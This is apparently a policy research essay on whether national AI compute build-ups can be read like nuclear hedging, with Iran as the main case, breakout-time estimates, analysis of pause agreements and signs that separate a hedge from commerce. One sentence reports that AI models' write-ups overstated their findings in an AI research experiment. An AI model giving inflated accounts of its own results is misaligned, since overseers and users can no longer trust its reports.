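Besides equipment, Bowen and Moran use evidence from how leaders describe the program and how they conduct diplomacy once other countries object. Iranian leaders presented enrichment as a sovereign right that the West wanted to take away. From 2002 to 2012, while the program advanced, their negotiators agreed to talks and then withdrew, or moved away from earlier agreements and proposed others. Western governments also missed chances for a settlement, as Bowen and Moran acknowledge, so the delays are weaker evidence of intent than the gap in capacity.

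The most telling evidence that Iran was hedging may be the limits it observed in its enrichment program. Israeli officials had signaled that they would not tolerate a stock of 240 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, about enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Iran stayed below that amount by converting some of its stock into an oxide unsuitable for weapons. A state keeping open the option to build a bomb would watch that limit closely, while one running a purely civilian fuel program would have little reason to, except to avoid being bombed. In August 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, said that Iran had so far decided not to enrich above 60 percent but was gaining experience with different machines and set-ups. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* reads this as an admission that Iran was deliberately making it easier to produce weapons-grade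 uranium later.

For two decades Iran's threat to build a bomb was only implicit, and officials cited a religious ruling by Khamenei against nuclear weapons. That changed in April 2024, when Iran and Israel attacked each other directly. The officer in charge of defending Iran's nuclear sites warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran revise its nuclear doctrine. In May, Kharrazi said that Iran had not decided to build a bomb but would have to change its doctrine if its existence were at stake. These statements come close to proving that Iran was deliberately keeping the option to build a bomb. But some of them were probably uncoordinated, and reflected a real argument inside the regime about what to do.

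Iran's output of uranium enriched to 60 percent was harder to interpret, because Iran changed it for diplomatic as well as technical reasons. It increased production in November 2023, just after an IAEA meeting ended without a formal censure, and diluted a little of the stock early the next year, when tension with the United States was rising. A state that wants a bargaining chip would behave in much the same way as one that wants the option to build a bomb, and Iran probably wanted both.

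From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian work on computer modeling, metallurgy and conventional explosives that could help in building a nuclear weapon. American officials said the work could narrow the gap in Iran's knowledge but did not amount to a decision to build a weapon. By July, the US intelligence community had dropped its standard statement that Iran was not carrying out the key activities needed for a testable device. Late that year or early the next, Iran reportedly began to explore quick ways to build a crude device. Both countries' agencies still judged that Khamenei had not given the order to build a weapon, so on their reading Iran was still hedging, though it was moving closer to a weapons program.

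In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and military leaders, and the United States bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz. The strikes set the program back severely but left the 60 percent uranium in tunnels too deep for American bombs. In February 2026 the two countries launched larger strikes aimed at toppling the government and destroying its conventional forces. The attacks show only what the attackers feared and thought they could get away with, not that Iran had decided to build a bomb. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* lists several causes besides the nuclear work, including Iran's battered air defenses, its missile production and President Trump's willingness to approve an Israeli attack. It adds that, at Iran's level of latency, doubt about weaponization could seem to decision-makers like "a distinction without a difference".

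### The five-condition test

The two cases and the definitions behind them yield five conditions that can apply to compute as well as to centrifuges.

- Nearness: the state could have the capability within a few years of deciding to get it. It would rely mainly on equipment, materials and people that it already has.
- Deliberate choice: people with authority over national policy built or kept the capacity at least partly in order to have the option. Capacity that grew for other reasons does not count until such people decide to preserve it for this one.
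- Restraint: the state has not begun the final effort, although it could. A state that holds off only because it does not know how to proceed is not restraining itself.
- Denial: the government tells others that it is not seeking the capability. It may advertise its technical skill while it does so, but mere silence is not denial.
- State control: the government owns the necessary capacity, or has the legal and practical power to direct it to this end. A private company's ambitions count only if the government has adopted them as its own.

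Deliberate choice and nearness follow directly from Levite, who described hedging as a strategy and gave it a time limit. Restraint does too, because an option is something its holder has not used. Narang makes restraint explicit, since in Switzer's summary all three kinds of hedging involve deliberately stopping short of the bomb. The rule that inability does not count as restraint is an adaptation. Nuclear analysts seldom need it, because a state that is near the bomb by their measures generally knows the remaining steps.

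The denial condition partly adapts the nuclear concept. Bowen and Moran say that a hedger has to keep plausibly denying military intent, and Iran did so. But Levite's definition does not require denial, and an insurance hedger such as Japan weakens its own denials whenever it hints at the conditions under which it would build a bomb. The condition is useful because it separates a hedge from a policy that a government pursues openly. A compute program that failed only this condition would still fit Levite's definition, and an analyst should report it as a near miss.

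State control is the largest difference between the nuclear and compute cases. Levite assumes it in the phrases "national strategy" and "indigenous technical capacity," and in the nuclear field that assumption is usually safe. Private utilities run most of Japan's reactors, for example, but they need government licenses and work under international inspection.

Until June 2025 Iran met all five conditions, though its weapons research in the final year weakened the case for the third. Japan clearly meets the conditions of nearness and restraint. Its leaders' statements are good evidence of choice, and its official denials are not wholehearted.

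### The objection that every advanced program is a hedge

If hedging requires only capacity and a conceivable wish to use it, the term covers much of the industrial world. Mehta and Whitlark count 31 countries that have possessed nuclear latency at some time, and far fewer ever built a weapon. Narang told MIT that hedging is very prominent and named Japan, South Korea, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Iran as examples. The definition's breadth is most a problem for his category of technical hedging, which covers states that face no pressing threat, have a nuclear industry and have "implicitly" not ruled out weapons. It is hard to see how such a state could show that it was not hedging without closing its nuclear industry. Ford (2024), in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, accepts that latency is real and gives some countries a degree of deterrence, but finds the concept "somewhat slippery".

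Levite, who wrote the definition, came to share part of this worry. Levite (2014) wrote that many activities essential to a bomb can also be explained by conventional defense, peaceful nuclear work or science. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, went further. Looking back at why so few suspected states ever acquired the bomb, he argued that intelligence estimates and academic studies had been skewed toward alarm and had found an intent to build weapons where there was little or none. He thought analysts had been much more inventive about why a state might want the bomb than about why a state that did not want it might look as if it did. He applied this argument even to activity that seems unmistakably aimed at weapons.

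Levite has continued to work on the subject, and *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) calls the threshold increasingly important for policy. His caution is about method, that analysts have to look as hard for innocent explanations as for incriminating ones.

Bowen and Moran's study of Iran counts the country's defiance before 2013 as a sign of hedging, and the concessions of President Hassan Rouhani, elected that year, as consistent with hedging because Iran would keep some enrichment and all of its knowledge. Under the 2015 framework, Iran was to give up about two-thirds of its centrifuges, and the State Department expected its breakout time to grow from two months to a year. If both expansion and retreat count as evidence of hedging, very little could refute the claim. Bowen and Moran's conclusion is probably still right, because other evidence supports it, including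 the concealed sites and the work under the defense ministry. An argument about a compute program that relied only on this kind of reasoning would deserve no weight.

The five conditions answer the objection only if a country can fail each of them. A large capacity must not count as evidence that a government chose to hedge, and an official denial of hedging must not count as proof of it. Under those rules, most of the 31 countries do not qualify as hedging, because there is no sign that their governments kept the capacity so that they could build a bomb.

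### Where the concept strains when it moves to AI

Bowen and Moran note that their framework assumes a state that has joined the NPT without nuclear weapons, and much of Iran's behavior makes sense only against that background. An Iranian leader who admitted to seeking the bomb would have been admitting that Iran had breached the treaty. No treaty bans superintelligence, so a government that sought it would have much less reason to deny doing so. Fear of sabotage might give it a reason, but it could also just say nothing, since no inspector is entitled to an answer. Analysts would also have less evidence, because much of what they know about Iran's centrifuges and uranium came from IAEA reports, and no equivalent agency inspects data centers.

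Superintelligence also has no proven design that a hedger could stop short of building. Every government has known since August 1945 that a nuclear bomb works, and physicists can say roughly how much material one needs. Israel could therefore set a red line in kilograms, and Iran could stay below it. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, or whether compute is the main thing missing. This undermines two conditions for hedging, because a government cannot be sure that it is near, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a government is holding back or does not know how to build one. The closest equivalent to stopping at 60 percent enrichment would be a rule against letting AI systems conduct AI research on their own, and that line is already blurry.

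Levite's definition of hedging includes "at least appearing to maintain" a viable option, and that phrase suits AI better than the rest of the definition. If nobody can verify that an option is viable, a state may still gain by appearing to have one, and rivals may respond to the appearance. But rivals would find it difficult to believe a promise to stop short of superintelligence. Iran struggled to convince its enemies that it would stay at the nuclear threshold, even with inspectors in its plants.

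Because compute has everyday uses, a surplus is also hard to demonstrate. Bowen and Moran could compare Iran's enrichment with the needs of a single reactor and find a large surplus. Demand for compute has no such ceiling, because customers and researchers can find work for almost any number of chips. Iran also endured years of sanctions to keep its centrifuges, which gave observers some evidence of how much it valued them. A country whose data centers earn money makes no such sacrifice, so its persistence reveals little about its government's aims.

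Private ownership makes it harder to say whose restraint counts. In the nuclear cases, the same government held the capacity and decided how far to go. In AI, a government might have no plan for superintelligence while a company on its territory pursues it as fast as it can. That government is not holding back unless it can stop the company and does so, but it is not racing either if it has never adopted the goal. If it knowingly protects the company's effort from foreign interference, the closest nuclear parallel may be the United States in the 1980s, which tolerated Pakistan's bomb program because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan.

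## Estimating the time from existing compute to superintelligence

Nuclear analysts can calculate a breakout time because they know how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its planning figure for one weapon. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, and the standard formula gives a little over 5,000 units to turn natural uranium into that much weapons-grade material. The rest is division:

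breakout time = separative work still to do ÷ separative work the plant does per year

A plant that does 10,000 units of enrichment work a year would need about six months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it started with natural uranium. If it started with a large enough stock of 60 percent enriched uranium, it would finish in two or three days, because most of the work is in the early stages and only about 60 units would remain. This is how Iran's breakout time could fall below a week, and why the 2015 agreement capped the country's stock of enriched uranium as well as its centrifuges.

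An estimate for AI includes a rate, in operations per second, and something like a stock, which is the models, data and research results that a country already holds. It has no threshold equivalent to the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 used in estimates of nuclear breakout time.

### The steps of a dash

A government that decided to build superintelligence would have to take chips away from their current users, connect them, complete at least one very large training run and do any remaining research.

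Taking the chips is mostly a legal and political problem, because the same hardware can do both inference and training. How much they help depends on how the government uses them. In the full-speed scenario of Gan's model, a leading developer uses half its compute for research into stronger models, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Cutting off every customer would nearly double the chips available for a training run, nearly halving the time it takes. But research would speed up by a little under 40 percent if, as Gan assumes, quadrupling the compute only doubles its pace.

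A single training run on a national fleet needs either one enormous site or very good links between many. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considers a one-site project in which the US government pools private chips and spends about the same share of national income as it spent on NASA at the peak of the Apollo program. It estimates that the project could assemble 27 million H100-equivalents and complete a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. The project would need an estimated 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and the paper suggests this could come from gas plants already planned for 2027.

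That power estimate is probably too low. It appears to count only 40 percent of the chips' full power because they would run at 40 percent of their peak speed, but chips running at that speed still draw most of their full power. Without that reduction, the same assumptions give about 18 gigawatts. Splitting the run between sites would ease the power problem but make it harder to connect the chips. New sites also take time to build. xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, but Berg and Ho say that 16 months would usually count as very impressive.

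The length of the training run is the easiest part to calculate. Suppose a government controls 5 million H100-equivalents and gets 40 percent of their peak speed, the share Berg and Ho use:

5,000,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 2 × 10^21 operations per second

This fleet could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about three days. How much longer a larger run would take depends partly on whether new chips keep arriving.

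| Size of run (operations) | Fleet stays the same | Fleet doubles every year | Fleet doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 58 days | 55 days | 52 days |
| 10^29 | 19 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 10^30 | 16 years | 3.6 years | 2.3 years |

The figures for growing fleets come from the formula (1/g) × ln(1 + g × T), where T is the time a fixed fleet would take and g is the fleet's growth rate. They assume the run can absorb new chips as they arrive and nobody cuts off the supply, which is a large assumption for a country that has just begun a dash. The times in the fixed-fleet column would double if the chips ran at 20 percent of peak speed, and halve if the whole run used 8-bit numbers, which H100s process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

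Nobody knows which row applies, if any. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) makes this point about dangerous AI in general and sets cautious limits for that reason. A run of 10^28 operations, about twenty times the size of Grok 4's, might produce a superintelligence or only a somewhat better chatbot. Current methods might not produce a superintelligence at any scale.

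The compute needed for a given result also falls as methods improve. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient, for a total of about 44 times if the gains multiply. A similar gain would shorten a job of 10^30 operations on the fixed fleet from 16 years to about four months. However, their training runs used at most 10^19 operations and their tests were fairly easy, so this rate may not hold for the largest models.

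The 58-day estimate for a run of 10^28 operations also leaves out most of the compute a developer uses. At the three companies Epoch AI studied, the final run took 10 to 23 percent of research compute. A dash with the same proportions would need about 4 × 10^28 to 10^29 operations in all, which would occupy the fleet for 8 to 19 months. A country that had already done many of the experiments could save much of that time, but some of the work has to happen in sequence, whatever the size of the fleet. Berg and Ho give the example of the smaller test runs that developers use to find problems before a big one, and suggest that such work partly explains why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected.

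### How quickly a rival could catch up

Gan's model of a pause, published in November 2026, addresses the narrower question of how long a rival that secretly continues would take to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field, which is still short of most definitions of superintelligence. A leader at full speed covers the distance in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

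follower's progress per month = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower progresses through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the ideas that reach it from the leader. Its own research depends on its compute and on the quality of its AI, since better models help with research. Diffusion closes about 10.6 percent of the remaining gap each month. It supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start but less as the gap narrows, so the follower has to close the rest of the gap mostly through its own slow research. This is why it takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

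If both countries honor the pause for a while before the follower starts to cheat, the catch-up time shrinks as their fleets grow. Compute doubles every six months in the model, but research capacity doubles only every 12 months because of diminishing returns. A secret program that starts after one year of the pause therefore catches up in 8.61 months, and one that starts after two years catches up in 5.74 months.

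The follower in this example is very weak, as its own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Gan also considers a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and gets no help from diffusion. It catches up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause and in 1.22 months after two years. This is less than the six-month lag because the leader covered the same ground earlier, with fewer chips. With half the leader's compute, the follower needs six months. A great power with a large fleet would be closer to these cases than to the main example, so 12 months is probably an overestimate for it.

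Most of the inputs are assumptions. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan fitted the follower's research speed and the rate of diffusion to match them. The result is therefore the fall from 12 months to 5.74 months, since the 12 months was an input. He also assumed how fast compute grows, how much a lack of compute slows research, and how much more productive research becomes between the two ends of the scale (ten times). Assuming that full-speed development takes 36 months rather than 18 raises the time after two years only to 5.80 months, but the result depends much more on how fast compute grows.

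Catching up with a paused leader is also easier than reaching superintelligence. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. For a hedging state, the model therefore measures only how long a rival would have to notice the cheating and respond.

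### Agreements that depend on the margin

Gan uses the shrinking catch-up time to estimate how long an agreement to pause could last. The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs, and neither government will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. With the values Gan chose for these costs and gains, the agreement needs a catch-up time of at least 6.89 months, and the follower's time falls below that after 18.9 months. If the leader needs a month to restart its program, the agreement could last only 14.8 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months.

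The monitoring in this calculation is fairly light. It is enough to make cheating a poor gamble, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. A government that believed a rival's success would be fatal would demand much more monitoring. Gan says that some of the national values in the calculation are not based on evidence, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

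Plan A is the most detailed proposal of this kind. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends it through a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart five years later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains how the two sides would check on each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to licensed data centers that both countries could inspect.

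The AI Futures Project expects this search to find 98.5 percent of existing chips. It estimates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. In May 2026 the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5 percent of them would complete a training run of 10^28 operations in less than three years. The longer estimate therefore assumes either that the project would need a larger run or that research would slow it. If a small team found a much more efficient method, the project could take much less time.

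A country could also break out openly by expelling the inspectors. Under Plan A, both countries raise the limit on their AI together, so neither has to make up the other's lead. For countries that are level in both compute and capability, Gan instead asks how big a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead is 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement lasts 12.4 months into the pause. If six months is enough, the agreement cannot begin. Plan A's pause lasts five years. Its inspections would be much more thorough than the minimum inspections that Gan prices, but both countries would remain close to superintelligence throughout, with large and growing fleets.

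Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop much earlier. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Several recent models exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24. The fleet of 5 million H100-equivalents could reach the upper limit in about eight minutes. A country that left the treaty with its chips could therefore exceed it almost at once, and its rivals would have to rely on the distance between its existing AI and superintelligence. The treaty would also ban research that advances toward superintelligence, because better algorithms would shorten that distance by letting a country do more with the same compute.

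Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They treat the time from today's best models to superintelligence as unknown.

### Whether compute is enough

A large compute fleet shortens the time needed for the missing research only if a country can turn compute into discoveries. It can do so by running more experiments or by running AI systems that do the researchers' work. The second method could make breakout times very short. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI would progress with a million AI researchers, all better than the best humans. They conclude that the existing debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realize, and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

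*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reported one such experiment in October 2026. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. After running experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. The models' write-ups also overstated their findings.

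*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. It argues that the benchmarks on which AI agents do well cover narrow tasks with easily checked results, and that much of AI research is different. In the case studies, the agents managed all the engineering, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results.

These tests are small. Owen and Bye's covers a single invention, and a government in a dash could spend millions of times as much and keep only the best of many attempts. Companies have also released stronger models since. The results still count against the idea that a country could have started a dash in 2026 and relied on AI in its data centers to do the missing research. *Technical primer*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in November 2026, likewise says that people still set research priorities and judge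 which ideas to pursue.

Other evidence suggests that progress is already speeding up. Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In November, OpenAI published the prediction errors of 13 of its models, going back to 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that this error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If better methods caused the change, a country with a fixed number of chips would be approaching superintelligence much faster than before, and counting its chips would not reveal this.

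gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, two years of human research took effect at about the same time, and the company had a large amount of unused compute to apply to it. On this account, the fast progress is a one-time recovery. The account fits the timing, since OpenAI released the first of the improved models at about the point where the trend changes. With less than a year of data after the change, it is too early to tell whether the new pace will last.

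Pretraining error is also an incomplete measure of capability. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining error leaves out these gains. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining error but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. A country could therefore make a large advance without a larger pretraining run, so the run sizes in the worked example are an even rougher guide than they look.

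METR also studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes its findings. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion.) Since October 2025, the company's models have improved about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the change, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

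Another LessWrong source, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), disputes the cause. It notes that OpenAI's progress had already doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's doubling might be the same improvement a year later. If so, it came from a method that people invented and would be little evidence about research by AI. The objection is serious because each company's progress has jumped like this only once. If AI were now adding a large boost of its own, OpenAI's progress should have sped up again.

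The AI Futures Project accepted the more dramatic reading. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 gives a unanimous forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence is a disputed estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and the forecast is only as reliable as that estimate. But the forecasters know the subject well and have publicly changed their minds, and a government would be unwise to base its plans on their being wrong.

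The evidence suggests that research limits progress more than the number of chips does, at least for a country that already has millions of them. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and AI researchers would need even more. If AI learns to do the research, compute will become the main limit, and a large national fleet of chips will be worth much more than it is now.

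### What range of breakout times is defensible

A country with leading AI companies and millions of chips under government direction might need as little as a year to reach superintelligence. That assumes the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, that the government acts quickly, and that the step from expert-level AI to superintelligence is short. Berg and Ho think pooling chips would by itself bring large training runs forward by about a year, although the research might not keep up. A breakout time of weeks would require a very fast intelligence recursion, and there is no evidence so far that one is possible.

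The upper end of the estimate is much harder to determine. Gan collects forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model for the time between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses top experts. The median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. These forecasts exclude the time needed to automate machine learning engineering and the time from surpassing top experts to superintelligence. A breakout time of more than fifteen years is therefore quite possible, even on the assumptions of people who expect rapid progress. If current methods turn out to be inadequate, the breakout time has no upper limit.

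On Gan's figures, being six months behind the leader would add perhaps 4 to 12 months to the estimate, which is small beside the other uncertainties. Doubling the fleet would also make little difference, since it would cut a run of 10^28 operations from 58 days to 29, while the uncertainty about research runs to years. A country with chips but no team able to train a leading model would first have to hire or steal the expertise, and no published estimate covers how long that would take.

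For the leading countries, the defensible range is from about one year to more than fifteen, and any narrower range requires a forecast about research. Such a country may be near enough to superintelligence to hedge, but its stock of chips is not enough to determine whether it is. The estimate would become much firmer if AI systems began to match human inventions in tests like Owen and Bye's, or if progress at several companies kept accelerating after the one-time gains had passed.

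## Telling a hedge from commerce, insurance and an open race

Governments and companies have at least five reasons to build a great deal of compute. They may expect a profit. A government may want a domestic industry, or insurance in case foreign suppliers cut it off. It may also be racing openly for superintelligence, or hedging. Each motive would lead to different finances, hardware and official statements, though these differences are not clear-cut and a real program often has several motives at once.

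| Explanation | Who pays | How full the chips are | How sites are connected | What is secret | What officials say |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Companies and their lenders | As full as customers and researchers can keep them | As well as the owner's own jobs need | Customers' data and training methods | Growth and investment |
| Industrial policy | Taxpayers, often through regional subsidies | Uneven, with some sites nearly empty | Poorly at first | Very little | Jobs and national technology |
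| Insurance | Taxpayers or domestic customers, who accept a higher price | Busy, with a margin for emergencies | Well enough to keep essential services running | Military and intelligence work | Sovereignty and resilience |
| Open race | Companies and the state, at almost any cost | Full, mostly with training and AI research | Very well, at a few huge sites | Methods, but not the goal | Winning |
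| Hedge | Companies for most of it, the state for what the market does not need | Full of work that can stop at short notice, or partly in reserve | Better than customers need | The plan for a dash | Peaceful uses, and no bid for superintelligence |

### What the explanations look like in practice

The insurance motive can justify a lot of hardware without any thought of superintelligence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that without domestic compute, a country's armed forces and intelligence agencies might depend on foreign providers that could throttle or cut their access in a crisis. Export controls, sanctions or a change in one company's policy could also restrict access for its hospitals and banks. AI services need a constant supply of computing, so a country cannot stockpile them as it can grain.

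A country that wants insurance mostly needs enough chips to keep existing models running, under owners that a foreign government cannot order to stop. A data center that Microsoft builds in Kenya is largely foreign-operated, so it provides less insurance than a locally operated one of the same size. A country that is hedging also cares about ownership, but it needs far more chips, set up to train new models. A fleet many times larger than the country's essential services could use is therefore hard to explain as insurance alone.

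*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) describes what an open race would involve. Webster's "sprinters" expect AGI to arrive soon and to give the first country that has it a lasting advantage. A government that agreed with them would build huge training campuses as fast as possible, hoard advanced chips and restrict its rival's supply. It would also make sacrifices elsewhere, and Webster's examples are scaling back or canceling the next American fighter aircraft and attack submarine. Such sacrifices would be good evidence of a race, because a government would not make them just to support a chatbot industry.

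Webster's "marathoners" think AI will spread gradually through the economy, and would rather build smaller data centers near their users. Webster prefers this approach for now, but says they could guard against being wrong through "pre-sprinter activities", such as preparing the ground for an enormous state campus devoted to AGI. This comes close to openly recommending a hedge, although the goal is AGI rather than superintelligence and he does not suggest denying it to others. A cleared site with a large grid connection and no tenant, controlled by a security agency, would fit that advice much better than another busy cloud region.

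### The Carnegie model and the case for profit

Profit is the simplest explanation for a privately financed data center. The best evidence for this is a financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues published at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in June 2026. It estimates what a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center would be worth in each of ten countries, including the United States, the United Arab Emirates, India and Germany.

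In the model, a large technology company pays for the site with its own cash and runs it for twelve years, replacing the chips every four. The chips are busy 70 percent of the time and at first rent for about $10 an hour each, with the price falling as they age. The model subtracts construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes from the revenue, and discounts future money at about 6 percent a year. To account for the site's value at the end of the twelve years, it adds eight times the site's average annual earnings (before interest, taxes and depreciation). The main results average a case in which the company uses gas generators until the grid connection is ready and a case in which it waits for the grid.

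In the United States, such a site is worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late reduces that value by about $550 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices double and $338 million if the site loses typical state tax breaks. Delay is expensive because the site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity.

Commercial incentives could explain haste that a foreign intelligence officer might read as preparation for an emergency. xAI's Colossus site in Tennessee uses about 460 megawatts of gas turbines, and OpenAI had the first phase of its Texas site running within thirteen months, by Carnegie's count. On Carnegie's figures, an ordinary company should be willing to pay at least double the normal American price for electricity to open one year sooner.

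The model shows that a data center can pay for itself at current prices, but not why anyone built it. Revenue matters more than any other input and is the least certain. A 5 percent rise in steady revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the site's value, and a similar fall in demand would presumably reduce it by about as much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that revenue is the same in every country and that later generations of chips will be about as profitable as this one. They acknowledge that both assumptions are controversial and test them separately.

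The model's ten countries do not include China, so it does not cover the largest state-led program. It covers privately financed sites and assigns no value to a government's wish for security or an option on superintelligence. A 100-megawatt site is too small for today's leading training runs. The economics could differ at the largest sites, where a bid for superintelligence would probably begin.

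Phillips-Robins and colleagues see a motive beyond profit, writing that companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centers "with a single goal: building transformative AI". A company that expects the best model to win the market has the same reason to hurry whether it cares about money or superintelligence, so no financial model can distinguish the two motives. Still, profit explains a private site in a rich market well enough that anyone who suspects a hedge needs separate evidence of what the government wants.

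### Signs that favor a hedge

Idle capacity seems the most obvious sign of a hedge, because a business loses money on it. By Carnegie's figures, an owner who kept a tenth of a new 100-megawatt site idle for the government would give up nearly $20 million in revenue every month. The owner would save little on electricity, which costs less than 5 percent of revenue in the model. Somebody would have to compensate the owner, and the payment would probably appear in a budget or a contract. Capacity that a government pays to keep idle is therefore good evidence of some kind of reserve.

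Idle capacity is much weaker evidence of a hedge when nobody is paying to keep it idle. Even the profitable site in the Carnegie model is idle 30 percent of the time. Webster mentions reports that many Chinese AI data centers stand unused. In *从一度电到“一度算力” 寻找智能时代的计量标尺* (王 and 杨, 2026), Fang Lei, chairman of a Chinese cloud company, gives a more ordinary explanation than a strategic reserve. He said few customers other than developers of large models can keep their chips more than 20 percent busy, because they rent by the month and use the hardware for a few days. High-end compute was scarce at the same time. Fang was advertising a service that charges by use, so he may overstate the waste, but the pattern is plausible.

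The Chinese government also appears to want idle chips put to use. MIIT's *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* launched a campaign to improve the country's computing infrastructure, and the translator's note lists reducing overcapacity among the ministry's aims. A planner who was secretly saving chips for a dash to superintelligence would be unlikely to support that aim.

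A hedger may not need idle chips. Chips lose value quickly, so it would be cheaper to let customers use them, while keeping the right to take them back, than to hold them in reserve. Full commercial use is therefore evidence of a profit motive rather than a hedge, but it doesn't rule out a hedge. The same is true of private finance.

Governments can also hold compute reserves for war. The Special Competitive Studies Project (2026), an American policy group, proposes a Strategic Compute Reserve for the Department of War. It cites the military's growing use of AI during the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, a recent American campaign. Daily use, measured in tokens (fragments of text) processed, rose at one point by 4,425 percent. This is only a proposal, but a government that adopted it would own spare chips for a reason unrelated to superintelligence.

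A subsidy beyond any commercial return is another sign of a hedge, but its purpose matters more than its size. India offers data center operators a twenty-year tax holiday. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than $500 million, about as much as the site would gain by opening a year earlier. Building in India is slow, so the government has an ordinary reason to compensate operators. An ordinary reason would be harder to find if a state bought very fast links between distant sites that no customer uses together, or paid for grid connections well beyond any tenant's needs.

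The links between sites need a close look because a national computing network can either send many small jobs to whichever site has room or join sites for one large training run, which requires much faster connections. China's network seems so far to do the first. An executive quoted in *织就算力一张网* (2026), a Chinese newspaper feature, said that better scheduling had raised use of the network's resources from under 50 percent to full load. China Daily (2026) reports that a test platform at Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen displays live data on the computing resources of ten clusters in eight regional hubs. Such an inventory would be useful to a government planning a dash toward superintelligence, but also to anyone trying to fill idle machines.

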